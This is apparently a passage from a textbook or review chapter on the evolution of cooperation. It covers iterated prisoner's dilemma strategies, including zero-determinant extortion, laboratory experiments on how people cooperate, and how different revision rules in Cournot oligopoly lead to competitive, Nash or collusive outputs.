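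García and van Veelen removed the limit on strategies almost entirely. Each player was a finite automaton, a machine whose state determines its move and changes in response to the opponent's moves. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or change which state came next, so any such machine could eventually appear. The simulations used a continuation probability of 0.75 and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, and a player who defected alone scored 4 instead of 5.

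Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, which differed in their levels of cooperation. With more than 500 players, over 80% of departures from an equilibrium began with a mutant that earned the same as the incumbents and allowed another strategy to invade. With 1,000 players, up to 100% of departures began this way.

García and van Veelen conclude that cooperation will eventually collapse, however sophisticated the strategies, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations are likely than on that sophistication. The first claim is too strong as a general rule because their players never made mistakes, so the exceptions Boyd identified in 1989 could not arise.

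### Recovering from a mistake

A memory-one strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In a long game with occasional mistakes, the first move has almost no effect on the average payoff, so the four probabilities are enough to describe the strategy.

| | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
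|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Suppose the first player mistakenly defects (D) instead of cooperating (C) in round 2.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
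|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Another mistake could restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long match, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average only 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

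Generous tit for tat forgives a defection a third of the time, so two such players return to cooperating after three rounds on average. Forgiving more often would reward defection. A player who defects once gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next if the opponent doesn't forgive. If the opponent forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is less than 2 when q is greater than one third.

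Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of such players in the early 1990s. Their 1992 model had only reactive strategies, which respond to the opponent's last move and ignore the player's own. It started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat, and no new ones appeared. As Brembs describes, strategies close to constant defection spread first by exploiting the most forgiving players. When those players ran out, the strategy close to tit for tat took over, and a more generous one then replaced it.

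This sequence depended on a strategy close to tit for tat being present at the start. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) notes that populations in those simulations usually ended up defecting. It also cites later work by Imhof and Nowak, who added mutation and found that the population kept cycling instead of staying at generous tit for tat.

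The next simulations, in Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 paper on win-stay, lose-shift, included mutation and allowed any memory-one strategy. Every run began with players who cooperated half the time, and a new strategy appeared every 100 generations on average. More than 80% of the 40 runs ended close to win-stay, lose-shift.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes and also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by random drift. If it defects against one by mistake, it earns 5 and so keeps defecting. But it does badly against a constant defector, because it cooperates in every other round. The defector earns 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, which is also what each player earns per round when two win-stay, lose-shift players meet. If the payoff for defecting alone were more than 5, defectors could invade. The strategies that evolved avoided the tie by cooperating slightly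 less than always after mutual defection, with a probability of 0.946 in one run.

### Dictating the relation between two scores

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found that by choosing the right four probabilities, a memory-one player can force the two players' scores into a fixed relation, whatever the opponent does. Researchers had studied the game for decades without noticing this.

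They proved it with determinants, which is why these strategies have the name "zero-determinant", but there is a shorter argument. Let X and Y play a very long match, and let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only Y defects, only X defects, and both defect. X cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after these outcomes. X's overall rate of cooperation is v₁ + v₂. Since X uses these probabilities in every round, it is also p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

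(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

This is true for any strategy Y uses. X chooses the four numbers that multiply the v's, so X can make the equation constrain the scores.

Suppose X wants its earnings above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, to be three times Y's. For each outcome, X calculates (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) and divides the result by 26, a constant large enough to give valid probabilities.

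| Outcome | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | First minus three times second | X then cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| Only Y defects | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Only X defects | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 = 0.27 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these probabilities, the equation becomes

(X's average score − 1) − 3 × (Y's average score − 1) = 0

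Y can raise its own score only by raising X's three times as much. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y 1.91 and X 3.73. Press and Dyson call this extortion. They also simulated an extortioner whose score rose five times as much as its opponent's, playing against opponents that kept making small changes to increase their own scores. In every run, the opponent ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score.

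Tit for tat is the special case in which X demands an equal share. With other choices of the four probabilities, X can fix Y's score at any value from 1 to 3, but X can't fix its own score. Press found the first of these strategies because a search program kept crashing. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, as he explains in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result.

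These calculations are for matches that never end. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) worked out what a player can enforce when each round may be the last, and how high the continuation probability must be, in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*. Extortion is still possible in games that are long enough, but tit for tat enforces exactly equal scores only if the game never ends, because otherwise the opponent's last defection may go unanswered.

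### Extortion and generosity in a population

When two extortioners meet, each enforces a rule that gives it three times the other's surplus above 1. Both rules can hold only if neither player has a surplus, so they earn 1 each, as Sigmund and Nowak pointed out in the online discussion. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and so earn this payoff more often.

| | Against extortioner | Against unconditional cooperator |
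|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1 | 3.73 |
| Unconditional cooperator earns | 1.91 | 3 |

Extortioners and cooperators play a Hawk–Dove game, and the population settles at four ninths extortioners. An extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but extortioners can't take over because a cooperator earns more against an extortioner than another extortioner would.

Extortioners can nevertheless help a population escape from defection. They earn 1 against defectors, the same as defectors earn against each other, so they can enter a population of defectors by drift. Cooperators who earn nothing against defectors earn 1.91 against extortioners. García and van Veelen cite a 2013 study in which Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund concluded that extortion can catalyze cooperation but is never the stable outcome.

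A generous player uses the same method but measures both scores from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, X can ensure that its shortfall from 3 is always twice Y's. One strategy that does this always cooperates if Y has just cooperated. If Y has just defected, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it defected. When two copies play each other, each one's shortfall must be twice the other's, so both shortfalls are zero and each copy earns 3.

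No opponent can average more than 3 against this generous player. If Y did, the rule would give X more than 3 as well, but two players can't earn more than 6 between them in any round. A constant defector averages 1.89, which is more than twice the generous player's 0.78 but much less than generous players earn from each other. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that such generous strategies resist invasion in large populations, and that evolution among memory-one strategies favours them disproportionately. But unconditional cooperators still earn 3 against them, so if players make no mistakes, the population can still drift towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can then exploit.

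Stewart and Plotkin had also entered both kinds of strategy in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The generous one had a high total score but won few matches, while the extortionate one had a low total score but won many. According to *The Art of War* (2015), Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that score-enforcing strategies, such as extortion, are unstable in general but can succeed if they identify their opponents and treat copies of themselves differently.

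People don't always give in to extortion, either. In 2014, Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched volunteers with computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the programs' earnings even more.

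Refusing to give in to extortion makes sense if the other player might relent, but not if its strategy is fixed. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports a later experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity when people knew they were playing a computer and the match was long enough. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. So the 2014 result probably reflects people's beliefs about their opponent as well as a dislike of unfairness.

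### Does a longer memory help?

Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one opponent. Such an opponent responds only to the last round, so a player with a longer memory gets the same average score as a memory-one player who cooperates equally often after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Dimou and McAvoy have since shown that any relation between the scores that a player can enforce with a longer memory can also be enforced by remembering only the previous round, although the player may have to remember its probability of cooperating in that round as well as the move it made.

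Despite both results, memory may still matter in a population, where opponents may have longer memories too. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) modelled players on a network who imitate their neighbours in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. A player who cooperates gives up c, and the other player receives b. The researchers asked how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

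In a network where cooperation requires a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 10 when players meet only once, endless games without mistakes lower that threshold to 3.4 if players choose among all deterministic reactive strategies, and to 1.9 if they choose among all deterministic memory-one strategies. Remembering more rounds lowers it further if games are likely to continue, but simpler strategies do better in short games.

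Sun and colleagues assume very weak selection, so all the strategies stay almost equally common. Their thresholds therefore compare whole sets of strategies and don't identify a winning strategy. The thresholds are also sensitive to mistakes, and with deterministic reactive strategies, any mistakes raise the threshold back to 10.

A player can also use a long history without remembering it in detail. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a strategy that keeps a single count. The count starts at zero, rises by one when both players make the same move and falls by one when they don't. The player cooperates only when the count is at its maximum. If the moves differ at that point, the count returns to zero instead of falling by one.

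With a maximum of 1, the counting strategy is win-stay, lose-shift with a defection at the start. A higher maximum means a longer punishment, so cooperation can survive when it brings less benefit. The strategy is an equilibrium if the maximum is at least c/(b − c). A maximum of 1 therefore requires b to be at least twice c, while a maximum of 5 is enough when b is only 1.2 times c. In the simulations, the strategy did better than memory-one and memory-two strategies. Like win-stay, lose-shift, it exploits unconditional cooperators. A rival strategy that counts the difference between the two players' defections had a slight edge over it when only the two were present. But unconditional cooperators could drift into a population of the rival, and the first strategy then took over.

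Some results about reactive strategies still hold when opponents can have longer memories. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) considers games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other does. The game with costs and benefits is one of these, but the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not.

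Against a reactive player in such a game, a player can always do as well as possible by repeating a single move, so it needs no memory. This makes it possible to list every equilibrium in which both players use the same reactive strategy. With two moves, there are three kinds, in which the players always cooperate with each other, always defect, or use both moves in a way that gives the opponent the same score whatever it does. Lesigang and colleagues then simulated imitation in a game with a third, moderately cooperative move. The equilibria that used the fewest moves arose more often and generally lasted longer. No other strategy does better against an equilibrium strategy than it does against itself, but others may do equally well and so can still drift in.

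### Players who adjust their own strategies

The cycles above come from copying and random mutation. Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who instead adjust their own reactive strategies, each making a small change in the direction that would most increase its payoff against the current population. Suppose an opponent's probability of cooperating is higher by r after a player cooperates than after it defects. Each extra act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by c and brings back rb on average, so cooperating more often raises its payoff if r exceeds c/b.

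In a simulation, 2,500 players started with random strategies, with b equal to twice c. Everyone soon stopped forgiving defections, because at first there was too little reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile. If all players adjusted at the same rate, they also stopped returning cooperation, and the population ended in constant defection.

If some players adjusted much more slowly than others, the slow ones were still returning cooperation when forgiveness disappeared. This made cooperation worthwhile for the rest, who moved to tit for tat and then to generous tit for tat. Forgiveness rose to just under one half, where r equals c/b and a player gains nothing by cooperating more or less often. The population stayed there and could recover after a disturbance. Populations with the same reactive strategies available keep cycling under imitation with mutation, so the cycles depend on how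 players revise their strategies as well as on which strategies are possible.

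## People playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory

People in a laboratory bring their own strategies, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides which strategies can appear and how players switch between them. In the usual experiment, students play a prisoner's dilemma for money against an anonymous partner. After each round, a computer continues the match with a known probability δ. When a match ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again, often dozens of times in a session.

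Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 matches each. In each round, a player earned 50 points for defecting while the other cooperated, 12 for cooperating while the other defected, and 25 if both defected. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and the probability δ that a match continued after each round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six conditions.

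The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round of a match. Later rounds are harder to compare because they depend on what has already happened. The tipping point is again the share of conditional cooperators needed for conditional cooperation to earn more than constant defection, so it is also the size of constant defection's basin of attraction.

| Mutual cooperation pays | δ | Tipping point | Cooperated in first match | Cooperated over all matches |
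|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 32 | 1/2 | None: defection always pays | 34% | 10% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every condition except the last, yet across all matches in those five conditions it ranged from 19% to 85%. In the first match, the cooperation rate had little relation to the tipping point. Students had to learn which choices earned more, which helps explain why early experiments, where people often played a single match, found that repetition made little difference to cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used data from 15 later papers to estimate the effect of experience under the payoffs of a 1978 experiment. They estimate that raising δ from about 0.1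 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

### Why the tipping point predicts better than equilibrium

Suppose we rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ the loss from cooperating against a defector. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

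δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

and it is risk-dominant, with a tipping point of at most one half, if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

The equilibrium condition leaves out ℓ because it assumes that players are certain their partner will cooperate. Someone meeting a stranger can't be certain of this, and has to consider how much they would lose by cooperating if the stranger defects.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In one combination, δ was 3/4, g was 1 and ℓ was 8. Cooperation was an equilibrium, since that required a δ of only 1/2, but the tipping point was 80%. By the seventh match, hardly anyone cooperated in the first round.

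Risk dominance predicts cooperation better, but it is still too coarse as a yes-or-no test. By the fifteenth match, 63% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant, and 20% where it was not. But cooperation rates differed widely between two conditions with δ = 7/8, even though cooperation was risk-dominant in both. With g and ℓ both one third, the tipping point was 5%, and 86% of subjects cooperated in the seventh match. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, the tipping point was 35%, and only about a third cooperated.

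The size of the basin also predicts cooperation better than the margin by which δ exceeds the minimum for equilibrium. In the 2011 experiment, that margin was 0.42 when mutual cooperation paid 48 and δ was 1/2, and 0.35 when it paid 40 and δ was 3/4. The second condition had more cooperation, as its lower tipping point would suggest. However, the tipping point puts the fourth and fifth rows of the table in the wrong order. In the pooled data, it mattered mainly when it was below one half. Those data also can't distinguish its effect from that of a closely related measure, the amount by which δ exceeds the threshold for risk dominance.

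Chance affects the outcome too. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely after a 15-round match than after a five-round one. A few lucky or unlucky matches could therefore push a group that starts near the tipping point toward either cooperation or defection. In the 2011 experiment, three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant still ended with less cooperation than they began with.

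People seem to cooperate mainly because they expect to gain from it. The survey cites an experiment in which people gave money to a stranger who could do nothing in return. Their generosity did not predict whether they cooperated in repeated games where cooperation was an equilibrium.

### Inferring rules from choices

Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced the strategy frequency estimation method to estimate which rules people follow. The researcher lists candidate rules and assumes that each subject sticks to one of them, apart from occasional mistakes. For each subject and each rule, the researcher calculates how likely the subject's choices would be under that rule, given what their partners did. The researcher then finds the share of subjects following each rule and the rate of mistakes that make all the observed choices most likely.

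Suppose a subject made 20 choices, of which 19 fit tit for tat and 16 fit grim trigger (cooperate until betrayed). If players make mistakes 5% of the time, a tit-for-tat player would be (0.95/0.05)³, or about 6,900, times as likely as a grim-trigger player to make these choices. But if both players had cooperated throughout, the two rules would fit equally well, so estimates of how people punish depend on the matches in which someone defects.

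Researchers can also ask subjects to write down their rules. In an experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2019, subjects first played normally, then specified what they would do after each outcome, and finally let these instructions play for them. The table compares the rules these subjects wrote with estimates from the 2011 subjects' choices, using 11 candidate rules. Both sets of figures are in the survey.

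| Mutual cooperation pays | δ | Constant defection: estimated / written | Tit for tat: estimated / written | Grim trigger: estimated / written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 91% / 53% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 6% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 49% / 25% | 24% / 19% | 0% / 36% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 66% / 47% | 23% / 10% | 0% / 10% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0% / 12% | 55% / 30% | 2% / 35% |

The gaps between the two columns aren't a fair test of the method, because the columns come from different people. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates with written rules for the same subjects and found that the two broadly agreed.

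Constant defection, tit for tat and grim trigger together accounted for most subjects in 15 of the 17 conditions in the survey. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in simulations with mutation, was never common.

The estimated shares depend heavily on the list of candidate strategies. For the condition where mutual cooperation paid 40 and δ was 3/4, an estimate with six candidates gave 33% tit for tat, 30% unconditional cooperation and 27% grim trigger. With 11 candidates, the figures were 21%, 0% and 4%. If the list leaves out a popular strategy, the estimate assigns its users to the most similar strategy on the list.

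### When moves go wrong

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added noise to the game in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In most of their conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The continuation probability was 7/8, so a match lasted eight rounds on average. Two people who always tried to cooperate would together defect by accident about twice in an average match.

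A single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players. A player who waits for two defections in a row before punishing is much less likely to punish an accident, because a cooperative partner will accidentally defect in both of two given rounds only one time in 64.

Many subjects used rules based on more than one previous round. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful rules were lenient, meaning that subjects who used them did not punish the first defection. Many of these rules were also forgiving, meaning that subjects tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Leniency lets a partner defect occasionally unpunished, but with this much noise its benefits outweighed that drawback.

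### Do people randomise?

The estimates so far assume that each person follows a definite rule and sometimes makes mistakes. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, reanalysed four experiments and concluded that individuals randomise. He proposed that they play a strategy called "semi-grim". A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with an intermediate probability if only one player defected, regardless of which one. For one condition from the 2011 experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55% of subjects played tit for tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% played semi-grim.

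Both accounts can fit the average because, as in Hawk–Dove, a population in which everyone randomises can behave the same on average as one split between fixed strategies. Suppose that people whose partner has just betrayed them cooperate again a third of the time. Everyone might cooperate with probability 1/3, or a third of people might always cooperate and the rest never. If we see each person in this situation three times, the two populations look like this.

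| Times a person cooperates | Everyone randomises | Everyone has a fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 67% |
| Once | 44% | 0% |
| Twice | 22% | 0% |
| All three times | 4% | 33% |

The average is one third in both columns, so telling them apart requires repeated observations of the same person, which are scarce. For instance, a grim-trigger player can be the only one to cooperate in at most one round of a match. Combining matches gives more observations, but it makes someone who switches between fixed rules from one match to the next look like a randomiser.

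In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) searched 10⁴⁶ combinations of fixed rules for the one that best fitted 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments, allowing for mistakes, random first moves and switching between matches. They compared this combination with a simple model that has three types of player. One type always defects. The other two are strong and cautious cooperators, who cooperate in the first round with probability 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. In later rounds, both cooperate with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after a one-sided defection and 0.1 after mutual defection. The simple model fitted significantly better for inexperienced subjects and slightly better for experienced ones.

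Dal Bó and Fréchette object that five fixed rules reproduce most play exactly, without allowing for any mistakes. After the fourth match, the rules account for 84% of play in matches of at least two rounds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a two-round match the rules cover three of the four possible sequences of moves, whatever the partner does first. The rules also account for most play in longer matches, where someone tossing a coin for each move would almost never fit them. But a semi-grim player could fit them, because long matches often consist mainly of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and after a round of either, semi-grim is as predictable as a fixed rule.

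### Letting people choose their own probabilities

Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked 124 subjects to specify their strategies directly. Each subject set a probability of cooperating, from 0% to 100%, for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After 20 practice matches, these probabilities determined the subjects' choices in the next 20 matches. Subjects could then revise the probabilities for a final 20 matches.

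In the final version, 67% of subjects randomised somewhere, but nobody had written semi-grim. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed each probability to be off by 25 percentage points, only ten people's strategies counted as semi-grim. A more typical randomiser cooperated 60% of the time after defecting alone and 25% after cooperating alone, which is a noisy version of tit for tat. Of the 39 people who didn't randomise, 37 wrote tit for tat, grim trigger or constant defection.

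Romero and Rosokha then estimated how common Breitmoser's six types were, using only the moves these instructions produced. The estimate assigned 35% of the population to semi-grim. But a good fit is poor evidence that anyone uses semi-grim, because the strategy can also fit the combined moves of people who follow several different rules. It correctly predicts what people do after mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which are the common situations, and its probability of cooperating in the rare ones can be adjusted to match the data.

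Between the two versions, 48 subjects also reduced how much they randomised and 24 increased it, and the less random strategies earned more. The slider may have encouraged randomising, since 99 of its 101 settings made the move random. In follow-up sessions, subjects could choose a definite move with a button and use rules based on more past rounds. Most strategies still had some randomness, but more people used definite rules with these longer memories.

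Backhaus and Breitmoser doubt that written rules show how people normally play. When people write a rule for 20 matches, the results of hundreds of separate gambles average out, so they may take risks they would find unattractive one move at a time. Romero and Rosokha's data give this worry some support. Subjects cooperated 35% of the time after being betrayed when they chose each move themselves, but only 12% of the time in the final 20 matches, when their written rules determined the moves. The change in incentives could explain the drop, but so could learning or more time to think.

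People are fairly predictable after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When only one player has defected, many respond inconsistently, though they don't all respond with the same probabilities, and at least some of the inconsistency fades with practice. The evidence therefore fits neither a population of identical randomisers nor one in which everybody follows a fixed rule.

### Predicting cooperation from learning

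Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) conclude that theory is better at describing when people cooperate than at predicting which strategies they will use. A model of learning may be able to predict cooperation without establishing which strategies people use. Dal Bó and Fréchette assumed that each student chooses between tit for tat and constant defection, based on beliefs about how common each is. After every match, the student updates these beliefs according to the partner's first move. Sessions simulated with this model differed from the real ones by about 5% on average.

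The simulations also suggest that if students played for much longer, cooperation would reach almost 100% in the most favourable condition. It would stay at around 40% when mutual cooperation paid 48 and δ was 1/2, even though cooperation was risk-dominant there. The simulations use learning rates estimated from the same students, so their close fit is not a test on new data.

Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder tested predictions on new data in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024). In their model, experience and payoffs affect only the first move of each match, and later moves depend only on the previous round's outcome. The model predicted cooperation at least as well as more complicated models and machine-learning methods.

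Backhaus and Breitmoser reach a compatible conclusion in the published version of *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Universität Bonn, 2026). They find that payoffs and δ mainly change the shares of defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators, and have little effect on how cooperators respond once a match is under way. They also find that these responses are largely insensitive to expected payoffs. By contrast, *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, an experiment that asked subjects what they expected their partners to do, found that most strategies made sense given the subject's own beliefs. Both findings can be true if the beliefs are wrong, and subjects did tend to underestimate how many others used less cooperative strategies.

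A model that learns from payoffs may not learn the way people do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of the long-run payoff from each move and sometimes try a move at random. With standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 combinations of payoffs and δ, and significantly more in eight. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 40 and δ was 3/4, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs less than 1%. With much more random exploration, the programs cooperated slightly more than people in the two conditions where δ was 0.95 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was 40 or 48.

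Both people and programs used tit for tat, but the programs hardly ever learned grim trigger. Some learned win-stay, lose-shift, and others learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so two of them playing together alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But the programs had trained with the same partner for up to a billion rounds. When Kasberger and colleagues had them change partners within larger groups, as people do in these experiments, the alternating rule disappeared and grim trigger became common.

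## Firms choosing output: how imitation and best reply lead to different markets

When a few firms sell the same product, how they revise their output can determine whether the market becomes competitive or collusive. The standard model is the Cournot oligopoly, which the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output.

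Suppose three firms each pay 20 to make a unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. A firm's profit is its output times the margin, which is the price minus 20.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum | 13⅓ | 60 | 533 |
| Nash equilibrium | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Competitive outcome | 26⅔ | 20 | 0 |

At the Nash equilibrium, 20 units is each firm's best choice when its rivals make 40 between them. A cartel would choose the joint maximum, but this isn't an equilibrium, because a firm could earn 711 by raising its output to 26⅔ while the others kept to the agreement. In the competitive outcome, which economists also call Walrasian, the price equals the cost of production.

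### Copying the top earner

Suppose the firms start at the Nash equilibrium and one of them makes 21 units instead of 20. The price falls from 40 to 39.

| | Output | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that expands | 21 | 400 | 399 |
| Each rival | 20 | 400 | 380 |

The expansion costs the firm 1 and each rival 20, so the firm that made the mistake is now the top earner. If the others copy it, each firm produces 21 and earns 357. If one firm then tries 22, it earns 352 while the others earn 336 each, so they copy that too. Cuts don't spread. A firm that goes from 20 to 19 also earns 399, but its rivals' profits rise to 420 each, so it copies them and returns to 20.

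All three firms have the same margin, so the difference between two firms' profits is the margin times the difference between their outputs. When the price is above cost, the largest firm earns the most, so imitation pushes output up. Imitation pushes output down when the price is below cost, because the smallest firm then loses the least.

Vega-Redondo (1997) proved this in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. In the model, firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period, but occasionally choose an output at random by mistake. As mistakes become very rare, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome. The reason is similar to that for the stag hunt. Whatever amount the firms are all making, one that switches to 26⅔ by mistake will earn more than the others, and they will copy it. But no single mistake can move the market away from the competitive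 outcome.

The theorem assumes that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that with even a slight cost difference, every outcome in which the firms produce equal amounts occurs some of the time in the long run. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 19.5 and all three produce 20 units. If this firm cuts its output to 19.6, it earns about 410 and its rivals earn 408, so they copy the cut. Repeated small cuts like this can move the market away from the competitive outcome.

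However, the competitive outcome still predicted output well when Apesteguia and colleagues ran experiments with unequal costs. A likely reason is that the only output cuts that can spread are small ones by the low-cost firm. In the example, if this firm cut output by more than about half a unit, it would earn less than its rivals and they would not copy it, but they would copy an increase larger than that by any firm.

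### Harming rivals more than yourself

A firm that expands beyond the Nash output lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits by more, which biologists call spite. The usual test for an ESS misses this relative advantage because it compares the mutant firm's profit with what its rivals earned before it expanded. By that test the Nash output is stable, since the mutant earns 399 and its rivals had each earned 400.

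In 1988, the economist Mark Schaffer proposed a version for finite populations, which compares the mutant's profit with the other firms' profits after it arrives. The Nash output fails this test because a mutant that makes one more unit earns 399 while the others earn 380. The competitive output of 26⅔ passes because a firm that changes its output in either direction does worse than its rivals. If it makes one unit less, the price rises to 21, and it earns 25⅔ while they earn 26⅔. If it makes one unit more, the price falls to 19, and it loses 27⅔ while they lose 26⅔.

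Spite works here because the firms hurt by the expansion are the only ones the expanding firm is compared with. If there were instead 1,000 separate markets with three firms each, all making 20 units, a firm that expanded to 21 would still earn more than its two rivals, but the other 2,997 firms would earn more than it did, at 400 each. Firms that copy the top earner in any market would therefore stay at 20. The effect depends on both how many firms share a market and how many compare themselves with one another. A handful of AI developers would have few firms outside their own market to copy.

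### Best replies and trial and error

Cournot assumed that each firm chooses the best reply to its rivals' last outputs. In the example, the best reply is half the difference between 80 and the rivals' total output. If all three firms start at 22, each faces a total of 44 and moves to 18. Each then faces 36 and moves back to 22, so the firms alternate between 22 and 18 forever. With four firms, the swings grow.

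These swings occur because all the firms move at once. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, proved that best replies do lead to the Nash equilibrium if each firm has some chance of having to keep its old output. The proof uses the product of all the firms' outputs and the margin. This product rises whenever a single firm raises its own profit, so a market in which firms move one at a time can never return to an earlier state. In simulations with four firms that could each adjust with probability 2/3, outputs came within 1% of equilibrium after 26.5 periods on average.

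A firm needs to know its demand and costs to calculate a best reply. A firm that knows only its own output and profit can still use trial and error, changing output in the same direction as before if its profit rose and reversing if it fell. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, showed that this leads to a collusive outcome.

Suppose all three firms happen to cut output from 20 to 19. Each one's profit rises from 400 to 437, so they all cut again. They continue down to 13, where each earns 533. At 12, profit falls to 528, so they raise output again. From then on they stay close to the joint maximum. Each firm responds as if its own cut had raised its profit, but a firm that cut from 20 to 19 alone would have earned only 399.

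Firms that start by changing output in opposite directions can still end up moving together. If one of two equal firms expands by a unit while the other cuts by a unit, the price stays the same. The first firm's profit rises and the second's falls, so the second reverses and both now expand. If firms take turns changing output instead, each one sees the effect of its own change alone, and the market goes to the Nash equilibrium.

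The same payoffs can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes.

| Revision rule | What a firm needs to know | Output per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the top earner | Every firm's output and profit | 26⅔ |
| Best reply, with some firms staying put each period | Demand, its own cost and its rivals' total output | 20 |
| Trial and error, all moving at once | Its own output and profit | Close to 13⅓ |

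### What students do with different information

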